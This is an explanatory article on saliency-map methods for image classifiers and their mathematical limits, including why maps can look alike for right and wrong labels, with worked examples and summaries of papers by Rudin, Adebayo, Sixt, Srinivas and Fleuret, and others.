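# How reliable saliency maps are as explanations of image classifiers, and why they can look the same for right and wrong answers

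## Saliency maps and the claim that they look alike for right and wrong answers

A saliency map is a heat map over a picture that gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to an image classifier's output. It is also called a sensitivity map or pixel attribution map. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "soup bowl". A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has been trained. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in their models, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a map could show a doctor which part of a medical image led to a recommendation.

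Critics object that saliency maps often trace the outlines in a picture regardless of the label, so a wrong label gets much the same map as a right one. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) illustrates this with maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look alike on the same picture. How far the objection holds depends on the method used to make the maps and on which maps one compares.

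### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel and so 150,528 numbers in all. The network passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one number for each label on its list, the class score or logit. Networks trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the early work on saliency maps, typically have 1,000 labels. If $x$ is the image and $S_c(x)$ the score of class $c$, the predicted class is the one with the highest score:

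$$\text{class}(x)=\operatorname{argmax}_{c}\,S_c(x)$$

A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

If a network had only two labels and gave "husky" a score of 5 and "flute" a score of 4, the probabilities would be about 0.73 and 0.27. The husky's probability can rise because its own score rises or because the flute's score falls. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used scores rather than probabilities when they generated artificial images typical of a class. They also based their saliency maps on scores, as most later methods do. Such a map concerns only one class's score and leaves out the rival classes.

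Every saliency map has a target class, the label whose score it describes. The network scores every label for every picture, so a user can request a map for any label, even one that nobody would apply to the picture. Users usually choose the predicted class, and Simonyan and colleagues published maps for that class only. A map is class-specific if it changes when the user picks a different target class.

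### What each method computes

The simplest map is the gradient, the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel:

$$M_c(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A pixel gets a large value if a tiny change in its brightness would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. For colour pictures, they kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels. This discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Computing the map takes only one pass of backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers to calculate the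 gradient.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The intuition again comes from linear models, where a pixel's weight times its value is exactly what it adds to the total. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, pointed out two side effects. A sharp black-to-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product of gradient and pixel value even if the gradient has none. And if black has the value zero, the product is always zero for black pixels, so the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

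Slopes have a further weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a one-variable example. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient credits the input with nothing, although the output would have been 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

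$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the target class. A pixel receives credit for the change in output as the picture fades in from the baseline. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so it averages one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, the whole change in output. In general, the values over all pixels sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Because of the factor in front, a pixel equal to the baseline still gets zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that a black baseline therefore fails on objects with black bodies.

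SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance. Raw gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the slope fluctuates sharply between images that no person could tell apart. Their method adds random noise to the picture $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n}M_c\big(x+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Averaging the maps keeps what neighbouring images have in common and cancels the speckle. In the experiments, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little difference.

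Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which let positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the slope at every unit whose input was negative. Springenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also blocked every slope that is itself negative:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf 1(x^{l}>0)\;\mathbf 1(R^{l+1}>0)\;R^{l+1}$$

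In this rule, $x^l$ is the unit's input, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal from the layer above, and $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose three units have inputs of 1, 1 and −1 and receive signals of 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1 from above. The ordinary gradient passes down 0.4, −0.5 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes down 0.4, 0 and 0. The resulting map is crisp because it keeps only paths along which each unit's input and incoming signal are both positive. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient, and Wang and colleagues consider the method's inability to find evidence against a class a clear drawback.

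Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and compute how strongly the target score responds to each one, averaged over its $Z$ grid positions. They then add the feature maps together with those averages as weights and set negative totals to zero:

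$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The Grad-CAM map is bright where the patterns that favour the target class occur. It is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, which software then stretches over the photograph. The feature maps are the same for every target class, and only the weights $\alpha_k^c$ differ. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

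The last two methods need no slopes at all. In occlusion, one covers a patch $p$ of the picture with a grey square, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score falls:

$$O_c(p)=S_c(x)-S_c(x\text{ with }p\text{ covered})$$

A patch of an image matters to a classifier if covering it lowers the class score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering one patch at a time, and tracked the probability of the correct class. When the square hid the dog's face, that probability fell steeply and the predicted label became "tennis ball".

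LIME extends the idea to many patches at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the picture into patches of similar pixels (super-pixels), grey out random combinations of them, and record the classifier's output $f$ for each altered picture. They then fit a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs, which counts altered pictures more heavily the closer they are to the original:

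$$\xi(x)=\operatorname{argmin}_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered picture, $z'$ the list of patches still visible in it, $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty that keeps the number of patches in the explanation small. The weights of $g$ show which patches raise or lower the target class's output near this picture. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. They needed about ten minutes per picture for a large network of the time. They also note that the method can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the model reacts to a colour cast over the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express.

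These formulas take the picture, the trained model, the target class, and in some cases settings such as a baseline or a noise level. The true label is not a separate input, though it shaped the model during training, and a researcher who knows it may choose it as the target class, as Zeiler and Fergus did. If a network labels a photograph "beagle", the map for "beagle" is the same whether the animal in that photograph is a beagle or a Labrador that resembles one.

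### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment, call for inherently interpretable models, whose own computation people can read as the explanation. She discusses saliency maps as part of this argument. Even when a classifier is right and an explanation approximates it correctly, she argues, the explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. A saliency map can help a user find the parts of a picture that the classifier ignores. For the parts it uses, the map shows where they are but not how the classifier uses them.

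Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same picture, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. If the husky map explains why the picture might show a husky, then the nearly identical flute map explains equally well why it might show a flute, so a reader who has only the maps cannot tell why the network prefers one label over the other. She expects this to happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges and a picture has the same edges whichever class the map is for. In the extreme case, the explanations for all classes "could be identical even if the model is always wrong".

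Rudin's last point is that papers tend to show only the map for the correct label. A reader sees a dog, the word "husky" and a bright patch over the dog, and connects the three. Showing the flute map as well would undermine that connection. Rudin considers the practice misleading because it can create unwarranted confidence in both the explanation method and the classifier.

The passage is weak evidence because it relies on one picture and gives no count to support the statement that identical maps are common. Rudin's criticism of how maps are presented fits some of the founding papers better than others. Simonyan and colleagues showed one map per picture, for the predicted class. But Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME explanations for the three most probable classes side by side, and Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog as their main example, with separate maps for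 each animal. So the test Rudin asks for was already in the literature, and its outcome varied with the method. She is still right that a map for one class, shown alone, gives no information on whether the map for another class would differ.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

People disagree about saliency maps partly because they want two different things from them. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A map that highlights the dog in a picture labelled "dog" is plausible. An edge detector, which is an untrained filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, could produce a similar map from a photograph of a dog on a plain background, but that map would explain nothing about any classifier because it was made without one.

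No method offers perfect faithfulness. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the model itself, and Selvaraju and colleagues make the same point about deep networks, whose full description nobody could understand. Ribeiro and colleagues require only local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour on pictures close to the one being explained.

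Even this is hard to measure. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen pictures and judged whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. They acknowledged that they relied on inspection because they had no ground truth, but inspection measures plausibility. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness. They used occlusion maps as the reference, because these record how the score changes when patches of the picture are hidden, and computed rank correlations over 2,510 pictures. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and guided Grad-CAM 0.261, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The ordering favours their method, but all of the correlations are low, and the reference is itself questionable. A picture with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture has become unusual. Sundararajan and colleagues could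 not think of an empirical test that would separate a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method or from such side effects of altering the picture.

In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, a network gives the label "greyhound" a probability of 35 per cent for a photograph of a dog beside a book. The gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, as most readers will conclude, or the region around the book may have influenced the score, which would make the implausible map the more faithful one. Molnar says nobody knows which is true.

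### Three comparisons inside one claim

"The maps look the same for right and wrong answers" can describe the result of any of three experiments, and it would mean something different in each.

One experiment, as in the husky and flute example, keeps the picture and the model fixed and changes the target class. If the maps match, they are not class-specific and cannot explain why the model chose one label over the other. Some overlap is legitimate. Faithful maps for "husky" and "malamute" should both cover the dog's face, since the face affects both scores. Even the flute map might legitimately cover the face, if the face strongly lowers the flute's score and the method discards the sign. The reader would then see two similar bright patches and could not tell that they represent opposite effects.

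How much the maps for two classes differ depends on the method. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found the guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" nearly identical, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for one and the dog for the other. They then showed 43 online workers maps from pictures with two labelled objects and asked which object each map depicted. The workers named the right one in 44.44 per cent of cases with guided backpropagation and 61.23 per cent with guided Grad-CAM. Smilkov and colleagues scaled the maps for two classes to the same range and subtracted one from the other. Guided backpropagation again separated the classes worst, and they left the reason as an open question.

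A second experiment keeps the picture the same but replaces a good model with a broken one. Matching maps are a more serious problem here. If the model's computation has changed in a way that matters for the picture but the map hasn't changed, the map is not describing that computation. Researchers later tested an extreme version of this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers.

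However, a model can be "broken" because its labels are swapped or because its weights are useless, and identical maps are a serious fault in the saliency method only in the second case. Suppose a classifier never errs on cats and dogs, and we swap the names of its two outputs. It is now always wrong, but its weights haven't changed, so the map for the winning output should stay the same, and it does. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a related axiom, implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs on every input should receive identical maps, even if they work differently inside. Rudin's remark about a model that is always wrong covers both swapped labels and useless weights.

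A milder form of the experiment compares a stronger network with a weaker one. Selvaraju and colleagues took VGG-16 and AlexNet, which had average precision scores of 79.09 and 69.20 on the same test collection, and kept only pictures that both had labelled correctly. From the maps alone, 54 workers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation maps therefore differed visibly between the two networks, even though they hardly changed between the cat and dog classes. Both networks were competent, however, so the result doesn't show how the maps would look for a network that had learned nothing.

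The remaining experiment keeps the same model and compares pictures it labels correctly with pictures it labels wrongly. This is closest to everyday use, since a person who consults a saliency map usually wants to know whether to believe the label. The engineering professor Oge Marques gives an example with dog breeds in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, an article on the blog of the software company MathWorks. Grad-CAM highlights the head of a dog whose breed the network has named correctly, and also the head of a Labrador retriever that the network has called a beagle. Marques finds the two maps equally convincing and lists this among the limitations of such maps.

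Both of those maps may be faithful, because a network can draw on the right region and still assign the wrong breed. A person telling a Labrador from a beagle would study the head too. In a similar case from Molnar's chapter, a network labels an octopus "eel" with a probability of 70 per cent, and the SmoothGrad map mostly covers the octopus. Selvaraju and colleagues examined pictures that VGG-16 had misclassified and reported that seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations, in part because some ImageNet pictures fit more than one label. They presented this as a strength because it helps people understand errors. The same finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch errors without knowing the true label, because mistakes then come with reasonable-looking maps too.

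Selvaraju and colleagues also forced an error by altering the photograph of the cat and the dog, imperceptibly to the eye, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" dropped from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They call this robustness, though the term more often describes an explanation that stays nearly the same when the prediction does too. The softmax formula suggests why the map could stay the same. A gap of about 46 points between the "airliner" and "boxer" scores is enough to produce such a low probability, and the gap can open because the "airliner" score rises sharply while the "boxer" score barely changes. A map of the "boxer" score would then change little. Software that rescales every Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 adds to the effect, because it makes a faint map look as bold as a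 strong one.

Maps can still expose some errors. Marques describes a classifier for huskies and wolves that was in effect a snow detector, because snow appeared with the wolves in its pictures. A LIME map marked the snow as the evidence. Snow was a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanied the label in the training data but had nothing to do with the animal. The map helped because the network was relying on the wrong part of the picture. With the Labrador, the map marked the part a person would have used, and the mistake lay in what the network computed from it.

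## Mathematical reasons why maps trace edges and ignore the class

A saliency map can trace outlines because of how convolution and ReLUs affect the gradients. It can look the same for "dog" and "cat" because both scores may depend mostly on the same pixels. Very small networks show both effects exactly. For the large networks used in practice, theorists have proved narrower results, most of them about particular methods and under assumptions that trained networks only partly meet.

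### Edges in a one-layer network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, analysed one of the smallest networks that contains a convolution. It slides a single filter across a grey picture, puts each result through a ReLU and adds up everything that comes out, a step called sum-pooling. In one dimension, with pixels $x_i$ and a filter of three weights, the filter result at position $i$ and the network's output are

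$$z_i=w_{-1}x_{i-1}+w_0x_i+w_1x_{i+1},\qquad \ell(x)=\sum_i\text{ReLU}(z_i)$$

Pixel $j$ enters three filter results: its own and those of its two neighbours. A positive result passes its weight back to the pixel, and a negative one passes back nothing. If $a_i$ is 1 where the unit at position $i$ is active and 0 where it is not, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}=a_{j+1}w_{-1}+a_jw_0+a_{j-1}w_1$$

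So the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In two dimensions, with a 3 by 3 filter, nine units matter, and they have 512 possible on-off patterns. The gradient at any pixel away from the border can therefore take at most 512 values, whatever the picture.

Take the untrained filter (1, −3, 1) and a row of six pixels with a step in the middle, (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5). The filter results at the second to fifth pixels are −1, 3, −9 and −5. Only the unit at the step is active, and the gradient is

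$$(0,\;1,\;-3,\;1,\;0,\;0)$$

The map is blank on both flat stretches and marks the edge. A step from 1 to 50 would give the same map because the same unit would be active.

Flat areas of the image need not be blank in the map. With the filter (−1, 3, −1) on a long row with the same step, every unit is active except the one at the last dark pixel. The gradient is then 1 along both flat stretches and 2, −2, 2 around the step, so the edge still stands out against a uniform background. Neither filter was trained, so these outlines cannot be evidence of anything the network learned.

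This network has a single output, so it has no classes. If we add classes by giving each class $c$ its own weight $v_c$ for the pooled total, the gradient for class $c$ is the same edge map multiplied by $v_c$. The maps for all classes are then identical once they are rescaled and their signs are removed. With many filters, each class mixes the filters' edge maps in its own proportions, so the maps can differ, but they are all uniform wherever the picture is uniform.

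The derivation relies on sum-pooling, which gives every position the same weight. If each position had its own weight for each class, the slopes in a flat area would vary with those weights and could hide the edge. Depth is another obstacle, because a unit in a late layer responds to a large part of the picture and so rarely covers a uniform area. Adebayo and colleagues prove nothing about stacked layers and write only that "perhaps a similar principle applies".

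### Multiplying by the picture

Gradient times input adds a second source of outlines because it makes the picture's own brightness part of the map. For the six-pixel row, the product is (0, 1, −3, 5, 0, 0). These values sum to 3, the network's output, so the map still divides the output correctly among the pixels.

How much of the picture gets through is easiest to see with random slopes. Suppose a scan of a handwritten digit has the pixels (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), where the ones are the pen stroke. One set of random slopes, (0.7, −0.4, 0.9, −0.6, 0.2), gives the product (0, 0, 0.9, −0.6, 0). Another, (−0.3, 0.8, −0.5, 0.7, −0.9), gives (0, 0, −0.5, 0.7, 0). The two sets have nothing to do with each other, yet both maps show the stroke and nothing else. In general, if the slopes $g_i$ are random and all come from the same distribution,

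$$\mathbb E\,|x_i g_i|=|x_i|\;\mathbb E\,|g_i|$$

and since the last factor is the same for every pixel, the average absolute map is simply the picture.

Integrated gradients has the same property, with the difference from the baseline in place of the pixel value. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a linear model with random weights. The plain gradient is white noise, while integrated gradients returns a noisy version of the photograph. Their formula contains a stray factor of one half, which would break completeness but wouldn't change how the map looks. They also multiplied pictures by random vectors and found that the picture's structure dominates the product, especially in sparse pictures such as digits on a black background. The signs of the values still carry information about the model, as the two digit maps show, but a viewer looking for a recognisable shape will find one in either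 case.

### What two scores have in common

Now take a model with two classes and only two pixels, with values $a$ and $b$:

$$S_{\text{dog}}=3a+b,\qquad S_{\text{cat}}=3a-b$$

At $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the dog score is 3.2 and the cat score is 2.8, so the model predicts "dog". The gradient is (3, 1) for the dog score and (3, −1) for the cat score. With absolute values, both maps are (3, 1), so pixel $a$ appears three times as important as pixel $b$ in each.

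Pixel $a$ has no influence on the answer because it raises both scores equally and cancels out of their difference, which is $2b$. Pixel values can be negative, because networks often receive pixels with the average subtracted. If $b$ changes to −0.2, the scores swap and the model answers "cat". The slopes don't depend on $b$, so both maps are still (3, 1). If the animal is a dog, the model has gone from a right answer to a wrong one, but the map for the winning label hasn't changed.

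A contrastive map repairs part of this. It shows what favours one class over another, and one computes it from the difference of the scores:

$$\frac{\partial\,(S_{\text{dog}}-S_{\text{cat}})}{\partial x}=(3,1)-(3,-1)=(0,\,2)$$

The map now marks only the pixel that decides the answer. Taking absolute values before subtracting would give (0, 0) instead. Multiplying the contrastive map by the input gives (0, 0.4), where 0.4 is the gap between the scores, and this becomes (0, −0.4) when $b$ changes sign.

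The contrastive gradient itself is (0, 2) for both values of $b$. It correctly shows that the choice between dog and cat depends on pixel $b$ but, like any map computed without the true label, it does not show when that choice is wrong.

The example applies to larger models in a weaker form. Any class score is the sum of the average score over all classes and a remainder specific to that class. If the slope of the average is much larger than the slopes of the remainders, the score maps for all classes look alike, but if it is small, the maps can differ. Both cases are mathematically possible, so only measurements on trained networks can show how often the shared part dominates.

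### Two probabilities always have the same absolute map

Some software computes maps from the probabilities instead of the scores; Wang and colleagues allow either in their definition. With two classes this has a consequence that no amount of training can change. The two probabilities add up to one at every picture, so their slopes add up to zero:

$$P_{\text{dog}}+P_{\text{cat}}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{\partial P_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x}=-\frac{\partial P_{\text{cat}}}{\partial x}$$

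In any two-class model whose probabilities have a gradient, the gradients of the two class probabilities are exact opposites, so their absolute maps are identical. This holds however deep the model is and whether its answer is right or wrong. For example, a network that sorts scans into "diseased" and "healthy" must give both labels the same absolute gradient map.

For the softmax, the slope is the contrastive map times a single number:

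$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x}=P_{\text{dog}}\,P_{\text{cat}}\,\frac{\partial\,(S_{\text{dog}}-S_{\text{cat}})}{\partial x}$$

In the example, the probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40, so the two gradients are (0, 0.48) and (0, −0.48). Pixel $a$ correctly gets zero in both. The identical maps are also correct here, because any change that makes "dog" more probable makes "cat" less probable by the same amount.

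The argument extends to other methods if their maps show the size of each change but ignore its sign. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives opposite maps for the two probabilities, and in occlusion, covering a patch lowers one probability by exactly as much as it raises the other. Without the sign, each method's two maps are identical. Grad-CAM instead sets negative totals to zero in its last step. Its maps for the two probabilities never overlap, because a cell that is positive for one class is negative for the other.

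With more than two classes, the slopes of all the probabilities still sum to zero, but no two of them need to be opposites. The general formula, which follows from one in an appendix by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x}=P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

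This map is also contrastive, because it compares the class with the average of all classes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a network gives "husky" 0.60, "malamute" 0.39 and "flute" 0.01. The husky and malamute gradients then nearly cancel, because what remains is the flute's gradient, which carries a factor of 0.01. Their absolute maps will usually be nearly identical. The flute's map compares the flute with the two dogs and can look quite different. The two-class proof therefore doesn't explain Rudin's matching maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". If those maps came from scores, a large shared part could explain the match, as could a method that hardly responds to the class.

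### Changing the scores without changing the answer

Srinivas and Fleuret made the shared part of the scores the centre of their argument. Take any differentiable function $g$ of the picture and add it to every class score:

$$\tilde S_c(x)=S_c(x)+g(x)$$

In the softmax, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and the model's answers therefore stay the same for every picture. But the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of $g$, and we can choose $g$ freely. In the dog-and-cat model, $3a$ is such a function. If we replace it with $3q$, where $q$ is a pixel in the corner of the picture, every score map will highlight the corner, while the model still gives the same answers.

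*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, the Grad-CAM maps computed from scores are strongly distorted and highlight the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from probabilities are unchanged.

The result is relevant to the early decision by Simonyan and colleagues to compute saliency maps from class scores. A map of one class's score leaves out the rival classes, so it can't separate features particular to that class from features all classes share. Most methods in common use inherit this limitation.

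Probability maps also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret add a fast, shallow ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the class's probability. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope at a pixel by up to 10. They also point out that the slope of the loss is close to zero when the network is very confident, so small disturbances left over from training can outweigh it.

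This shows that the probabilities alone don't determine the score maps, not that ordinary networks contain a misleading $g$. It leaves open why score gradients in trained networks look so orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret offer a hypothesis based on reading $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant, as a measure of how typical the picture $x$ is of class $c$. On this reading, the gradient for the class "dog" indicates which changes would make the picture a more typical dog, rather than what separates dogs from cats.

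To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, with an extra penalty (score-matching) that pushes this hidden model of typical pictures towards the real data. They trained others with a penalty that pushes it away. The first penalty made the gradients better at finding pixels that could be removed without loss of accuracy, and the second made them worse. Gradients from the score-matched network even identified the ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This is a problem for the view that a gradient map explains the particular model it came from. However, the score-matching penalty lowered accuracy from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce the alignment. They advise against using tools based on score gradients.

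### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Earlier experiments had found guided backpropagation the least responsive to the target class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proposed a reason. They studied a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that gives every filter at every position its own weight for each class. All the weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the number of filters is large enough, guided backpropagation for any class $k$ approximately returns the input:

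$$s_k(x)\approx x$$

A random filter is active on a small patch of the image if multiplying the two pixel by pixel gives a positive sum, which means the filter points at least partly in the same direction as the patch. The active filters are otherwise random, so their other components cancel on average, leaving a copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters after discarding those with a negative class weight. Which filters it discards depends on the class, but the remaining ones still average out to the patch.

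The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, so it subtracts half of the copies from the other half. Nie and colleagues prove that the gradient map in the same network is random noise. Every position in this network has its own weight, and the map no longer shows the edges seen in the sum-pooling network. In the sum-pooling network, all the weights above the ReLU equal one, so guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map.

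In this simple model, whether a filter is active depends on the pattern in a patch, not its overall brightness. Evenly dim and evenly bright patches therefore produce the same copy, and the places where brightness changes stand out. Nie and colleagues credit Leon Sixt with finding an error in their proof of the recovery result, but the averaging step described here still holds.

Small filters make the input image much easier to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their tests, a convolutional network with 64 filters recovered the image more clearly than a network with 70,000 hidden units and no local filters. They extended the argument to deeper random networks and confirmed it on VGG-16 with random weights, where guided backpropagation reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

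For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument rather than a theorem. Trained first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map recovers only part of the image. Two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 had very similar weight distributions. Nie and colleagues infer that the backward signal from every unit in that layer produces nearly the same map, so the way a class combines the units hardly affects the result. But two units are weak evidence about a layer of thousands, and similar weight distributions don't guarantee similar maps.

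Their measurements support the conclusion better than this argument does. They compared the maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The distance between the maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the trained network called it a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. A large change between classes doesn't prove that a map is useful, since the random network's gradient maps also changed with the class and showed only noise. The theory covers guided backpropagation and its older relative, the deconvolutional network, but not Grad-CAM, LIME or integrated gradients.

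### Backward rules that lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different mechanism in methods that replace the gradient with a rule for dividing up credit. The best known, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the class score and works backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's credit among the units that fed it. One popular version counts only positive contributions, as do the related methods deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the credit by a matrix (a table of numbers) with no negative entries.

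Repeated mixing of this kind wipes out differences. Suppose that each layer has two units and passes credit back according to

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Let "dog" start with the credit (1, 0) and "cat" with (0, 1). After one layer, the credits are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after two they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). Each layer shrinks the difference to a fifth. After five layers, the credits are (0.50016, 0.49984) and (0.49984, 0.50016), and no viewer could tell the two maps apart. Negative entries in a layer's matrix can prevent this. The matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) only rotates the credits, so "dog" and "cat" stay at right angles through any number of layers.

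The general version is a theorem by Sixt and colleagues about an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the product of all the matrices converges to a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can change only the map's strength or sign. Normalising the map removes the difference in strength.

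Real networks have a finite number of layers, and convolutions slow the process down because they mix only neighbouring positions, so how far it gets has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues compared LRP maps from VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on one picture and found them practically identical. Over 200 pictures, they compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class using a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

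The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the true gradient or treat the model as a black box. Sixt and colleagues say the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME avoid this particular problem. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to the picture with its response to a reference picture, also avoids it because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed as predicted. Guided backpropagation also fails, but for the reason Nie and colleagues gave. The explanation for another affected method, PatternAttribution, is based on observations from one set of weights, not on a proof.

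Contrastive versions of these methods exist, but they help only to a limited extent. Contrastive LRP makes one map for the class and one for all the other classes, then subtracts. In the two-unit example, subtraction after five layers leaves (0.00032, −0.00032), which software can scale up to full brightness. The result looks specific to the class, but nearly all the detail that the later layers could have supplied is lost before the subtraction. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative numbers only in the last layer, and Sixt and colleagues argue that a few more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive to the class again.

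Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few users noticed the defect. The usual image datasets show one kind of object per image, so users don't see a map for "cat" highlight a dog. Users can also blame the network when a map looks odd. Sixt and colleagues concede that the defect may do little harm where simple local features are enough. They give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains no competing evidence.

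### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Integrated gradients avoids the loss of class information and satisfies completeness, which means its values add up to the right total. But for a colour picture of the usual size, completeness gives only one equation for more than 150,000 unknowns. Wang and colleagues warn that axioms like completeness may be necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful explanation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such axioms are not sufficient.

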